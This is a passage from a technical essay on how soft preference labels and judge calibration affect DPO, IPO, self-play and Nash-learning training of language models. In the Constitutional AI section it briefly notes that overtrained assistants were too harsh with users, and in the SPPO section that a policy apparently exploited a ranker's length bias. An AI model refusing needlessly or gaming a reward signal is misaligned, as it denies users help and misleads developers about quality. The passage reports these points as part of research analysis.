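where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels $Z$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in rewards is the log-odds of the preference, so

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} = \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta} = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\beta}.$$

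The left-hand side, the log-ratio gap, measures how much training has raised the log-odds of writing A rather than B, in nats (units of natural logarithm). Training therefore multiplies the odds by $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{1/\beta}$. With β at 0.1, a common setting, this factor is the preference odds raised to the tenth power.

DPO reaches the same gap without a separate reward model. Let $h$ be β times the policy's log-ratio gap. With a soft label $p$, the loss and its slope are

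$$L(h) = -p\log\sigma(h) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(h)\big), \qquad \frac{dL}{dh} = \sigma(h)-p.$$

This is the loss that trains reward models, with $h$ in place of the score gap. It is lowest when $h$ equals the log-odds of the label, $\operatorname{logit}(p)$, so the log-ratio gap is again $\operatorname{logit}(p)/\beta$. With a hard label, $p$ is 1 and the loss has a negative slope for every $h$, so a wider gap lowers the loss whatever β is.

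| Label for A | Log-odds | Gap at β = 0.1, in nats | Change in the odds of writing A rather than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 4.1 | × 58 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 13.9 | × 1 million |
| 0.97 | 3.48 | 34.8 | × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | × 10²⁰ |
| 1 (hard label) | infinite | infinite | no limit |

Even with the correct label for the loan pair, if the reference policy writes A and B equally often, a policy trained at this KL strength writes A 58 times as often as B, although only 60% of people prefer A. The policy would split its answers 60 to 40 only if β were 1. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a similar result for a related loss, whose best policy depends on the Bradley-Terry rewards divided by an adjustable parameter. When the parameter is 1, the policy reproduces the vote shares, and as it approaches zero, the policy approaches always writing the highest-reward response.

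The judge's 0.97 does the most harm when the reference policy strongly favours B. Log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens, so whole responses can easily differ by tens of nats. Suppose B is 20 nats more likely than A under the reference policy. Training on a label of 0.60 leaves B 16 nats more likely, and the policy almost never writes A. Training on 0.97 makes A 15 nats more likely than B.

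Real training stops before any gap becomes infinite, and similar pairs update the same parameters, so they partly share a gap, which reduces some errors. For example, the earlier reasoning judge gave A 0.99 in seven runs out of ten and 0.01 in the other three. A model that fits all ten as soft labels learns their average, 0.70. If the developer instead uses the judge's log-odds directly as rewards, they average 1.84, equivalent to a probability of 0.86. Fitting a reward model to the noisy labels first therefore produces smaller errors than using each noisy log-odds value as a reward.

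### Uniform overconfidence acts like a lower KL strength

Suppose a judge multiplies every log-odds by the same factor $c$. The training goal becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right),$$

and the $c$ outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. Training on the exaggerated rewards at strength β gives the same optimum as training on the correct rewards at strength β/c. The loan judge's log-odds are 8.6 times too large. If it exaggerated every pair that much, a β of 0.1 would act like 0.012, and raising β to 0.86 would restore the intended policy. For soft-label DPO, the equivalence also requires a policy flexible enough to fit every pair.

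Developers who try several values of β and keep the best policy would correct such an error without noticing it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. This would correct the error automatically, because if a judge's log-odds were all doubled, the adjustment would settle on a β twice as large.

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by $T$, which has the same effect as multiplying β by $T$. Kargi and Salinas greatly improved a judge's calibration by halving its score gaps, but a developer could have reached the same policy by tuning β on the raw gaps. Temperature scaling is still useful to someone who can't train with several values of β. It also matters when a dataset mixes sources, such as human votes on some pairs and a judge's probabilities on others, because a single β can't suit sources with different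 scales.

### Errors that vary between pairs

A single β also can't correct a judge's overconfidence if it varies by topic. Suppose 70% of people prefer the better response on every coding pair and every advice pair. The judge correctly gives 0.70 on coding, but on advice it triples the log-odds and gives 0.93. With correct labels and a β of 0.1, the intended gap is 8.5 nats for both topics.

| KL strength | Gap on coding pairs | Gap on advice pairs |
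|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 25.4 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 8.5 |

At every strength, the advice gap is three times the coding gap, so the developer has to choose between overtraining on advice and undertraining on coding. Fitting a separate scale for each topic, as Sood does, would fix this if each topic had enough votes.

A correction fitted on one kind of task can worsen calibration on others. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a Platt correction to a judge's token probabilities on answers to maths problems, then applied it to four other kinds of task. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on maths from 0.133 to 0.062 but raised it on all four others. The largest increase, from 0.199 to 0.300, was on following precise instructions. These figures measure calibration to correctness, but a correction fitted to vote shares on one topic could fail on others in the same way.

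Many training methods normalise rewards within each prompt, which removes some of these errors. The mildest version subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, so this step can't correct errors in the gaps between rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The division corrects errors that multiply all the reward gaps for a prompt by the same factor. With two responses, the rewards become +1 and −1 whatever the size of the gap between them, so tripling the gap on advice pairs has no effect.

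But the division also removes real differences between prompts. A pair on which people split 52 to 48 changes the policy as much as one on which they split 97 to 3. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a variant of GRPO that omits the division to preserve the scale of their calibrated rewards.

*InfAlign* (2024) shows how much the spread of rewards varies between prompts. It scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. It calls a reward calibrated if it equals the response's rank among responses from the reference policy, a definition that doesn't involve vote shares. For most prompts the rewards were far from the ranks, by an amount that depended on the prompt. Some of this variation may reflect real preferences, since the answers to one question can be nearly equal in quality while the answers to another differ greatly. Replacing rewards with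 ranks would give every prompt the same spread, even where the differences in spread reflect real preferences.

Normalising within a prompt cannot remove a bias between its responses. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds for every hundred words of extra length. If two responses are equally good but one is a hundred words longer, a β of 0.1 turns that bonus into 5 nats. The longer response then becomes about 150 times more likely, relative to the shorter one, than it was under the reference policy. If 60% of people prefer the shorter response, the bias lowers its log-odds from 0.41 to −0.09, and the judge ranks it second. Raising β weakens the policy's shift towards the longer response but cannot reverse it.

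### Is the order of the rewards enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. They write that changing the rewards without changing their order would alter the preference probabilities but "won't affect optimization results". They therefore propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts from one response alone whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's logit as the reward.

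Sun and colleagues tested more than 12,000 configurations, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. But they evaluated every reward model by best-of-500 selection, because training a separate policy for each configuration would have been impractical. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so this test couldn't have shown any harm from distorted gaps between them.

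With a KL penalty, the claim is false. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses that beat a third 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the reward is the log-odds of winning, training makes the second response ten times more likely relative to the first when β is 1, and ten billion times more likely when β is 0.1. Few readers would notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it.

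Their remedy keeps the order but changes the spacing. They define a good response as one that people would prefer to a chosen comparison response, and they want the policy to write what the reference policy would write if it wrote only good responses. By Bayes' rule, this target is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)$. Matching it to the formula for the best policy shows that the reward should be the logarithm of a probability rather than its log-odds:

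$$u(y) = \log P(\text{good}\mid y) = \log\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{comparison}})\big).$$

Under this reward, an increase from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the relative probability by 1.01 when β is 1 and by 1.09 when β is 0.1.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with the original and the transformed rewards at several KL strengths. For harmlessness, the comparison response was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set the comparison reward at the 85th percentile of the starting model's own responses. At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed rewards had higher win rates, as judged by two other models, even though both rewards rank responses in the same order.

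The transformation also limits the harm from an overconfident judge, but mainly when the judge favours the response. If a response beats the comparison response 60% of the time and the judge outputs 0.97, the reward is too high by 3.07 on the log-odds scale but by only 0.48 after the transformation. If the response wins 40% of the time and the judge outputs 0.03, the reward is too low by 3.07 on the log-odds scale and still by 2.59 after the transformation. Doubling the log-odds doesn't double the transformed reward, so raising β no longer cancels uniform overconfidence exactly.

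The spacing of rewards affects the speed of training as well as its end point. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated one reward model as the true measure of quality. They made a copy that ranked every pair of responses the same way but gave typical responses much more closely spaced rewards. They then put several reward models, including the copy, on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each. The true reward rose more slowly with the copy than with learned reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of response pairs from the policy.

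The reason is that reinforcement learning gets its signal from differences in reward between the responses that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those rewards. A judge that gives nearly every pair a probability close to 0.5 would therefore train a policy slowly even if it always ranked the responses correctly. Exaggerated gaps can have drawbacks, though. When training continued long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner with the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell, while accurate ones typically reached a given quality with less drift from the starting policy.

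### Soft labels in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* contains the best-known comparison of soft and hard labels, which is also one of the earliest. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's assistant to be harmless using a language model's judgments in place of human ones. The judge read two responses along with one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the less harmful response, and they used its normalised probabilities for the answers "(A)" and "(B)" as labels. They trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these labels and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. The labels therefore affected the policy through differences in reward, which are on the log-odds scale.

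When the judge answered without written reasoning, soft labels led to "much better results" than hard ones. When it reasoned first, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained policies gave more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% improved them further. Bai and colleagues report no numbers for these comparisons.

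They suspect that soft labels helped because they were fairly well calibrated. As evidence, they plot the judge's probabilities against the correct answers to 438 comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers, and the two match reasonably well. But unlike hard labels, soft labels vary from pair to pair, and they are less extreme on average, so they also restrain the policy.

The clamping results suggest that clamping helped by weakening the training on harmlessness. If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, clamping to 40–60% turns nearly every label into 0.40 or 0.60, and these labels carry no more information than hard ones about which pairs are close. Moving the limit from 0.80 to 0.60 divides the log-odds by 3.4, which is like multiplying β by 3.4 for the harmlessness labels alone. The human labels for helpfulness didn't change, so the clamp also reduced the weight of harmlessness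 relative to helpfulness. That could easily have helped, because overtrained versions of the assistant were too harsh with users and added stock phrases of reassurance to most answers.

A label of 0.60 may also have been closer to the truth on average, since crowdworkers and researchers had often disagreed in Anthropic's earlier work. But this would show only that a better overall scale helps. A researcher could test whether the differences between pairs matter by shuffling the soft labels among pairs with the same verdict. The labels would be just as moderate but would no longer indicate which pairs were close. If the shuffled labels trained an equally good policy, the whole benefit would come from the labels being moderate.

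Token probabilities have since become a standard source of soft labels. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists them alongside repeated verdicts and directly stated scores, and cites Lee and colleagues at Google for the method. Lee and colleagues compared training on human feedback with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which Anthropic had introduced with Constitutional AI. In a survey of related methods, Agnihotri and Kapoor say that the version of RLAIF that uses a judge's scores directly as rewards has no calibration step.

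### Smoothing, noise correction and geometric averaging

DPO with hard labels always favours a wider gap, so a wrong label can do a lot of harm. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that DPO was the most sensitive to label noise of the methods it tested. It trained policies on labels from a small probe, and four people compared 250 pairs of the resulting responses. DPO did worse with the probe's labels than with the original ones, though clearly better than with random labels. IPO, which aims for a finite gap even with hard labels, did better with the probe's labels than with the original or random labels.

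Label smoothing is the simplest way to give DPO a finite target. It replaces every 1 with $1-\varepsilon$, so with ε at 0.1 and β at 0.1, every pair has a target gap of 22 nats. The loss is the same as for soft labels, and researchers call both conservative DPO. The best value for $1-\varepsilon$ is the rate at which people's votes match the labels. If a random person agrees with the judge's verdict 75% of the time, ε should be 0.25, which gives a target gap of 11 nats at the same β. This corrects the average strength of the labels but treats close and lopsided pairs alike, as clamping does.

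Noise-robust losses can make the opposite adjustment. One kind assumes that each recorded vote had a known chance ε of being flipped by mistake, and recovers the share $p$ before the mistakes from the recorded share $q$:

$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

In the loan pair, 60% of recorded votes are for A. With ε at 0.1, this correction raises that share to 0.625, while smoothing each vote by the same amount lowers it to 0.58. The correction is right if the minority voters clicked the wrong button, but it makes the label overconfident if they prefer the shorter answer.

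Another noise-robust loss, ROPO, adds a term proportional to $\sigma(-h)$ to the DPO loss. This term has an upper limit, so its gradient is small for pairs whose labels strongly contradict the policy, which reduces their relative influence. But with a hard label, the combined loss still falls as the gap widens, so ROPO doesn't set a finite target for the gap.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the soft label in a different way. It replaces the probability of the winning response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(A)^{p}\,\pi(B)^{1-p}$, and swaps the weights for the losing response. If A is the favoured response, so that $p$ is at least 0.5, the loss simplifies to

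$$L(h) = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,h\big).$$

When training starts and $h$ is zero, this loss has the same slope as ordinary soft-label DPO, of size $p-0.5$, but the two differ later. For the loan pair, soft-label DPO raises $h$ to 0.41 and pulls it back if it goes higher. Under geometric averaging, the slope at that point has only fallen from 0.100 to 0.096, and it is still 0.067 when $h$ reaches 3.48. Any label above 0.5 therefore has an infinite target, as a hard label does. The probability determines only how fast the policy moves, so even a well-calibrated 0.60 doesn't limit how strongly the policy comes to favour A.

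The experiments trained a small PaLM 2 model on labels from a larger one, averaged over both orders of the responses. In the usual public datasets, most of these labels were above 0.95. To get more moderate ones, the researchers built new pairs in which the larger model's response competed with the dataset's preferred response. They did this for summaries, for helpful and harmless dialogue, and for plans for everyday tasks. They also made two subsets of the plans with fewer confident labels. The hard labels came from rounding the soft ones. The table shows how often each trained policy beat responses from the larger PaLM 2 model:

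| Training pairs | DPO, hard labels | DPO, soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, only labels below 0.8 | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, few confident labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Ordinary soft labels did worse than hard ones on five of the six datasets, and by 16 points where every label was moderate. This seems to contradict Constitutional AI. Soft-label DPO did learn the preferences better, and the proposed explanation is that this doesn't guarantee better text. When the trained policies had to predict the judge's verdicts on pairs that included GPT-4's responses, the accuracy of hard-label DPO fell from 94% to 62%, while soft-label DPO was the most accurate overall. But the policies wrote their test responses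 by always choosing the most likely next token, and even if a policy fits the preferences accurately, its most likely response can have a low reward.

KL strength offers a simpler explanation. When β is 0.1, labels below 0.8 set target gaps under 14 nats, while rounding them up to 1 removes the limit. If both methods used a similar β, soft labels restrained the policy much more, and a lower β might have removed the difference. The same study illustrates this with a toy problem in which 100 actions have known rewards. With β at 1, the final policy under soft labels still favours the low-reward actions that were common in the training data. Reducing β would move it towards the high-reward ones. For the language models, the study shows how results change with β for hard labels and for geometric averaging, which did best at 0.1 and 0.3. A similar comparison for soft labels would show whether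 their targets were wrong or only too weak at the chosen β.

These results also can't show whether calibration helps, because the model that produced the labels also judged the final responses, with no human ratings as a check. If that model is overconfident or biased toward a certain style, a policy that follows its labels more aggressively will score higher.

### Trials of recalibrated labels

The most direct test would be to train copies of the same policy on a judge's raw probabilities, on recalibrated ones and on hard labels, then ask people to compare the results. No trial found so far does this. *CHARM* comes close for reward models. It retrained several on two versions of the same kind of preference data, and only the version corrected with human votes from Chatbot Arena clearly improved their benchmark scores. But a better score for a reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy.

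Agnihotri and Kapoor did train policies. They used GRPO to improve a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model at maths, changing only the reward. One reward came from a 27-billion-parameter judge's token probabilities. Another came from a model that their own company had built from the same judge, with an added layer that outputs a probability for each possible answer. They calibrated both with a Platt correction fitted to about 1,000 labelled answers. The other two rewards were an exact check against the answer key and a coin flip. The table shows the accuracy of each policy on 500 held-out problems, and how far each judge's probabilities were from the truth on the policy's own answers during training:

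| Reward | Accuracy after training | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | – |
| Judge's token probabilities, calibrated | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Company's model, calibrated | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

Halving the calibration error was associated with a gain of only 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). The better-calibrated model also ranked answers more accurately, so even a clear gain wouldn't have isolated the effect of calibration. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, which left little for either judge to distinguish. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each version once and didn't train on either judge's uncalibrated probabilities.

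A second experiment used only problems that the starting model usually failed. The company's model became overconfident on them, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were. The resulting policy scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the lower score to the overconfidence. Another possible cause is compressed gaps between rewards, as in the experiments of Razin and colleagues. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for correct steps, so right answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key would give 1 and 0.

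These experiments concern correct answers rather than preferences, and they use probabilities as rewards instead of log-odds. A trial of preference labels would also have to tune β separately for raw, recalibrated and hard labels. With β fixed, recalibration would usually shrink the gaps and keep the policy closer to the reference, which alone could improve or worsen the result.

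## Objectives that use win rates: IPO, self-play and Nash learning

When training uses log-odds, a single label can move the policy without limit. An overconfident label does much less harm if the objective averages probabilities against several opponents into a win rate, because no response can win more than 100% of its comparisons. But the win rate depends on the size of each probability, so a judge that picks every winner correctly can still get the win rate wrong.

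### IPO's limit on each label

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) to fix DPO's unlimited gaps. It rewards each response $y$ with its win rate $w(y)$ against a fixed opponent, usually the model that wrote the training responses. The best policy has the same form as in reward maximisation, with the win rate in place of the reward, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out:

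$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}, \qquad \text{log-ratio gap} = \frac{w(A)-w(B)}{\beta}.$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1/β, which is 10 nats when β is 0.1.

Suppose the opponent writes only the two loan responses, each half the time, and a share $p$ of people prefer A. Each response ties with itself, so the two win rates differ by $p - 0.5$. The table compares the resulting gaps with those from soft-label DPO at the same β of 0.1:

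| Label for A | Soft-label DPO gap, in nats | IPO gap, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.97 | 34.8 | 4.7 |
| 1 (hard label) | infinite | 5.0 |

The loan judge's 0.97 makes the gap 30.7 nats too wide under DPO but only 3.7 nats too wide under IPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same explanation in terms of the KL penalty. DPO's implied reward has no upper bound and can overwhelm the penalty, while IPO's reward can't.

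IPO can learn from single votes without anyone estimating $p$. If $g$ is the log-ratio gap in favour of the response that the voter chose, the loss for one vote is

$$\left(g - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At a β of 0.1, the target gap is +5 nats for each vote for A and −5 for each vote for B. The average of the targets minimizes squared error, so 60 votes for A and 40 for B give a gap of 1 nat, as in the table. With more than two responses, a policy usually can't match the average target for every pair at once. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes squared error across all pairs is the one whose gaps equal the differences in win rate divided by β.

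The limit matters most when votes are scarce. If 80% of people prefer A, three voters will all choose A about half the time. DPO's optimal policy for those three votes never produces B, whatever the value of β. Under IPO, the gap rises only from the correct 3 nats to 5. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward models are less prone to this problem than DPO because developers regularise them, which keeps them from fitting unanimous votes exactly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

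Limiting the gap also limits how much training can correct. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference policy favours the losing response by more than 1/(2β) nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. In the earlier example, B started 20 nats more likely than A. With unanimous votes for A and a β of 0.1, IPO leaves B 15 nats more likely. Putting A ahead would take a β below 0.025, which would also widen every other gap at least fourfold. Leaving B ahead may be acceptable if people are split 60 to 40, but not if B states the wrong monthly payment.

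### Correct verdicts, wrong order

Suppose the opponent has three equally likely responses to a prompt. Response A beats each of them 55% of the time. Response B beats the first 95% of the time and loses narrowly to the other two. The table shows what happens when a judge triples every log-odds, and when someone rounds every probability to 0 or 1:

| Probabilities used | Response | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Win rate |
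|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Log-odds tripled | A | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Rounded | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

All three versions have the same winner in each of the six comparisons, but only the true shares put B first. With a β of 0.1, training on the true shares moves the policy 0.67 nats towards B, while training on the rounded ones moves it 6.7 nats towards A. A developer who runs IPO on a judge's verdicts instead of the votes of randomly chosen people is training on rounded shares.

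Changing β would fix this if training used log-odds, but it can't when training uses win rates. The exaggeration pushes narrow wins and losses further from 0.5, while B's large win has little room to rise because a probability can't exceed 1. Doubling the log-odds makes the two responses' win rates almost equal, at about 0.60 each, and a slightly larger factor reverses their order. After that, changing β only changes how strongly the policy favours the wrong response. Temperature scaling fixes the problem because it restores the probabilities before training averages them.

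An error is harmless here if it multiplies every probability's distance from 0.5 by the same factor $c < 1$. All differences in win rate then shrink by that factor too, so training at strength β behaves like training on the true shares at β/c. Random mistakes in recording votes have this effect. If one vote in ten goes to the wrong response by accident, every margin shrinks by a fifth, and a β of 0.1 acts like 0.125. Position bias has the same effect if the judge ignores the content and picks the first response on a fixed fraction of its answers, provided the developer averages its probabilities over both orders. The averages are still closer to 0.5 than the judge's underlying probabilities, but the factor is the same for every pair, so only the effective β changes.

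The reversal can't happen if people's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. A response with a higher score then does better against every opponent, so rounding or stretching the probabilities can't rank it below a response with a lower score. The preferences in the table don't fit such a model. A does equally well against all three opponents, which would require the opponents to have the same score, but B's results against them differ widely.

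The order of A and B also depends on how often the opponent produces each response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a formula for IPO's best policy with separate inputs for the preference probabilities, the mix of responses in the comparisons and the reference policy. In the example, B leads only because of its win over the first response. If that response makes up less than a fifth of the comparisons, A has the higher win rate, even with perfectly calibrated probabilities.

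### Self-play on PairRM's probabilities

Self-play replaces the fixed opponent with the policy from the previous round. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), Wu and colleagues start from a standard method for solving games, which multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta w(y)}$, where $w(y)$ is now the response's win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$. They approximate this step with a regression:

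$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(w(y) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2.$$

A response should become more or less likely in proportion to how far its win rate is above or below one half. The coefficient $\eta$ is the reciprocal of β, except that the penalty is for drifting from the previous round's policy rather than from the original model.

DPO and IPO control only the gap between two responses, so both can become less likely as long as the losing response falls further. SPPO gives each response its own target, which requires a baseline, the win rate at which a response's probability should stay the same. Wu and colleagues set this baseline to one half, which they derive by assuming that preferences are as disordered as possible, with a coin flip deciding every pair. If people ranked all the responses in one strict order, the correct baseline at the paper's setting of $\eta$ would be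 close to 1, and only the very best responses should become more likely.

They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models for three rounds, with about 20,000 prompts per round. For each prompt, the policy wrote five responses, and PairRM, the small pairwise ranker, compared them all. They trained on the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. The win rate for each of these two was its average probability of beating the five responses, with its probability against itself set to one half.

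With $\eta$ set to 1,000, the limits on the targets are very loose. If PairRM gives a response a 0.97 probability of beating each of the other four, its estimated win rate is 0.876 and its target is a rise of 376 nats. If the correct probability were 0.60, the target would be 80 nats. Many such targets are impossible to reach, because a response that starts with a probability of $e^{-200}$ can gain at most 200 nats before it becomes certain, and training stops long before then. While the policy is still far from its targets, the strength of each update is roughly proportional to the target, so PairRM's overconfidence makes the update for this response about 4.7 times too strong. As in geometric averaging, the probability mainly weights the example and does little to set an end point.

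Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with DPO and IPO, running each for three rounds on responses that PairRM had ranked. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rates are length-controlled, meaning a statistical adjustment removes the judge's preference for longer answers. Before training, the Mistral 7B model had a win rate of 17.1%, and its answers averaged 1,676 characters.

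| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

IPO's decline shows that a biased ranker can harm a policy even when the targets are limited. PairRM itself ranked IPO's final policy above SPPO's. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. A small, consistent bias can accumulate over many pairs even if no single pair can move the policy far.

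SPPO's advantage over DPO and IPO doesn't show that PairRM's probabilities are accurate. SPPO used those probabilities, while DPO and IPO used only the winner and loser, but the losses also differed in other ways. In a more direct test, SPPO estimated win rates from only the winner and loser instead of all five responses, which lowered the highest possible estimate from 0.9 to 0.75 and shrank the targets. The final length-controlled win rate was 28.3%, almost the same as before, although the uncorrected win rate fell from 31.0% to 28.2%. At least on this benchmark, the results weren't very sensitive to the exact size of the targets.

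### The game behind Nash learning

Nash learning looks for a policy that does well against any opponent, so the developer doesn't have to choose a particular opponent. Munos and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pick a policy. The first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response, and the second player's payoff is one minus that probability. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Because the game treats both players alike, it has an equilibrium in which they use the same policy, and no other policy beats that one more than half the time.

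If one response beats every other, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to write that response every time. Its margins don't matter, so a judge could turn 0.51 into 0.99 without changing the result. The size of the probabilities starts to matter when preferences are circular. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium then mixes all three responses:

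| Probabilities used | A over B | B over C | C over A | Equilibrium: A | Equilibrium: B | Equilibrium: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Rounded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin of A over B is 0.4 and the other two margins are 0.1, so C gets four times the share of A or B. We can check the first row with a policy that always writes A. It ties with A, beats B 90% of the time and beats C 40% of the time, so its average win rate is 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5. The sum for B or C is also 0.5, so no opponent can average more than 0.5.

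Rounding keeps all three verdicts correct but loses this guarantee. A policy that always writes A wins 60% of comparisons against one that writes each response a third of the time.

A KL penalty reduces the effect of the probabilities but doesn't remove it. In this example, with a β of 0.1 and a reference policy that writes each response equally often, the equilibrium is about 39% A, 13% B and 48% C. With rounded probabilities, it is still one third each. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with the penalty always has exactly one equilibrium.

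They also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than reward maximisation to small changes in the population. In their circular population, three equally common types of people produce an equilibrium that gives each response a probability of one third. If one type falls to 30% and the others rise to 35%, the equilibrium shifts only to 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward with no KL penalty would instead always write one response, and a small shift the other way would change which one. A slightly miscalibrated judge would cause the same kinds of change. But the advantage is specific to circular preferences. Without a penalty, if A beats every other response but beats B only 51% of the time, an error of two points on that pair can move the whole equilibrium from A to B.

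### Why the sampled responses matter

Munos and colleagues give another reason to train on a pairwise model. They prove that if a Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses appear in the training comparisons. The proof uses the fact, described earlier, that a fitted reward model correctly predicts each response's average win rate over the mix of responses it was trained on. If the model gets a pair wrong, making one response in that pair more common gives the wrong prediction more weight in the other response's average. The old rewards then no longer produce the correct average, so the fit has to change.

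Their circular population shows how large the effect can be. Most people in it prefer the second response to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second. If the three responses are equally common in training, their fitted rewards are equal. If the first is twice as common as each of the others, the second's reward rises because it usually beats the first, and the third's falls because it usually loses to the first. The fitted rewards then imply that 58% of people prefer the second response to the third, when only 33% do.

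In the ideal case, a pairwise model avoids this problem, because its correct output for a pair is the share of people who prefer A, however often the pair appears. Munos and colleagues expect this to help when developers train over several rounds, since they could keep adding data to one preference model instead of starting again. They acknowledge that with limited data, a pairwise model will still be less accurate on kinds of pairs that are rare in its training data.

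### Choosing an opponent in practice

SPPO and Nash learning both aim for an equilibrium, but their guarantees differ. SPPO's guarantee is for the average of all the policies over many small steps and assumes each regression fits perfectly, but the experiments took three large steps. Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, has a guarantee for the final policy, so the earlier ones don't need to be stored. At each step, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy. After $T$ steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At a β of 0.1, that bound falls below 1 nat after about 800 steps. The proof assumes the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, which a language model can't do.

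As Wu and colleagues note, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* showed that continually training a policy with IPO on its own responses also amounts to looking for the equilibrium of the game.

Munos and colleagues tested several opponents on a summarisation task. A large PaLM 2 model then compared the trained policies. The table shows how often it preferred each one to the starting model and to a policy trained on an ordinary reward model:

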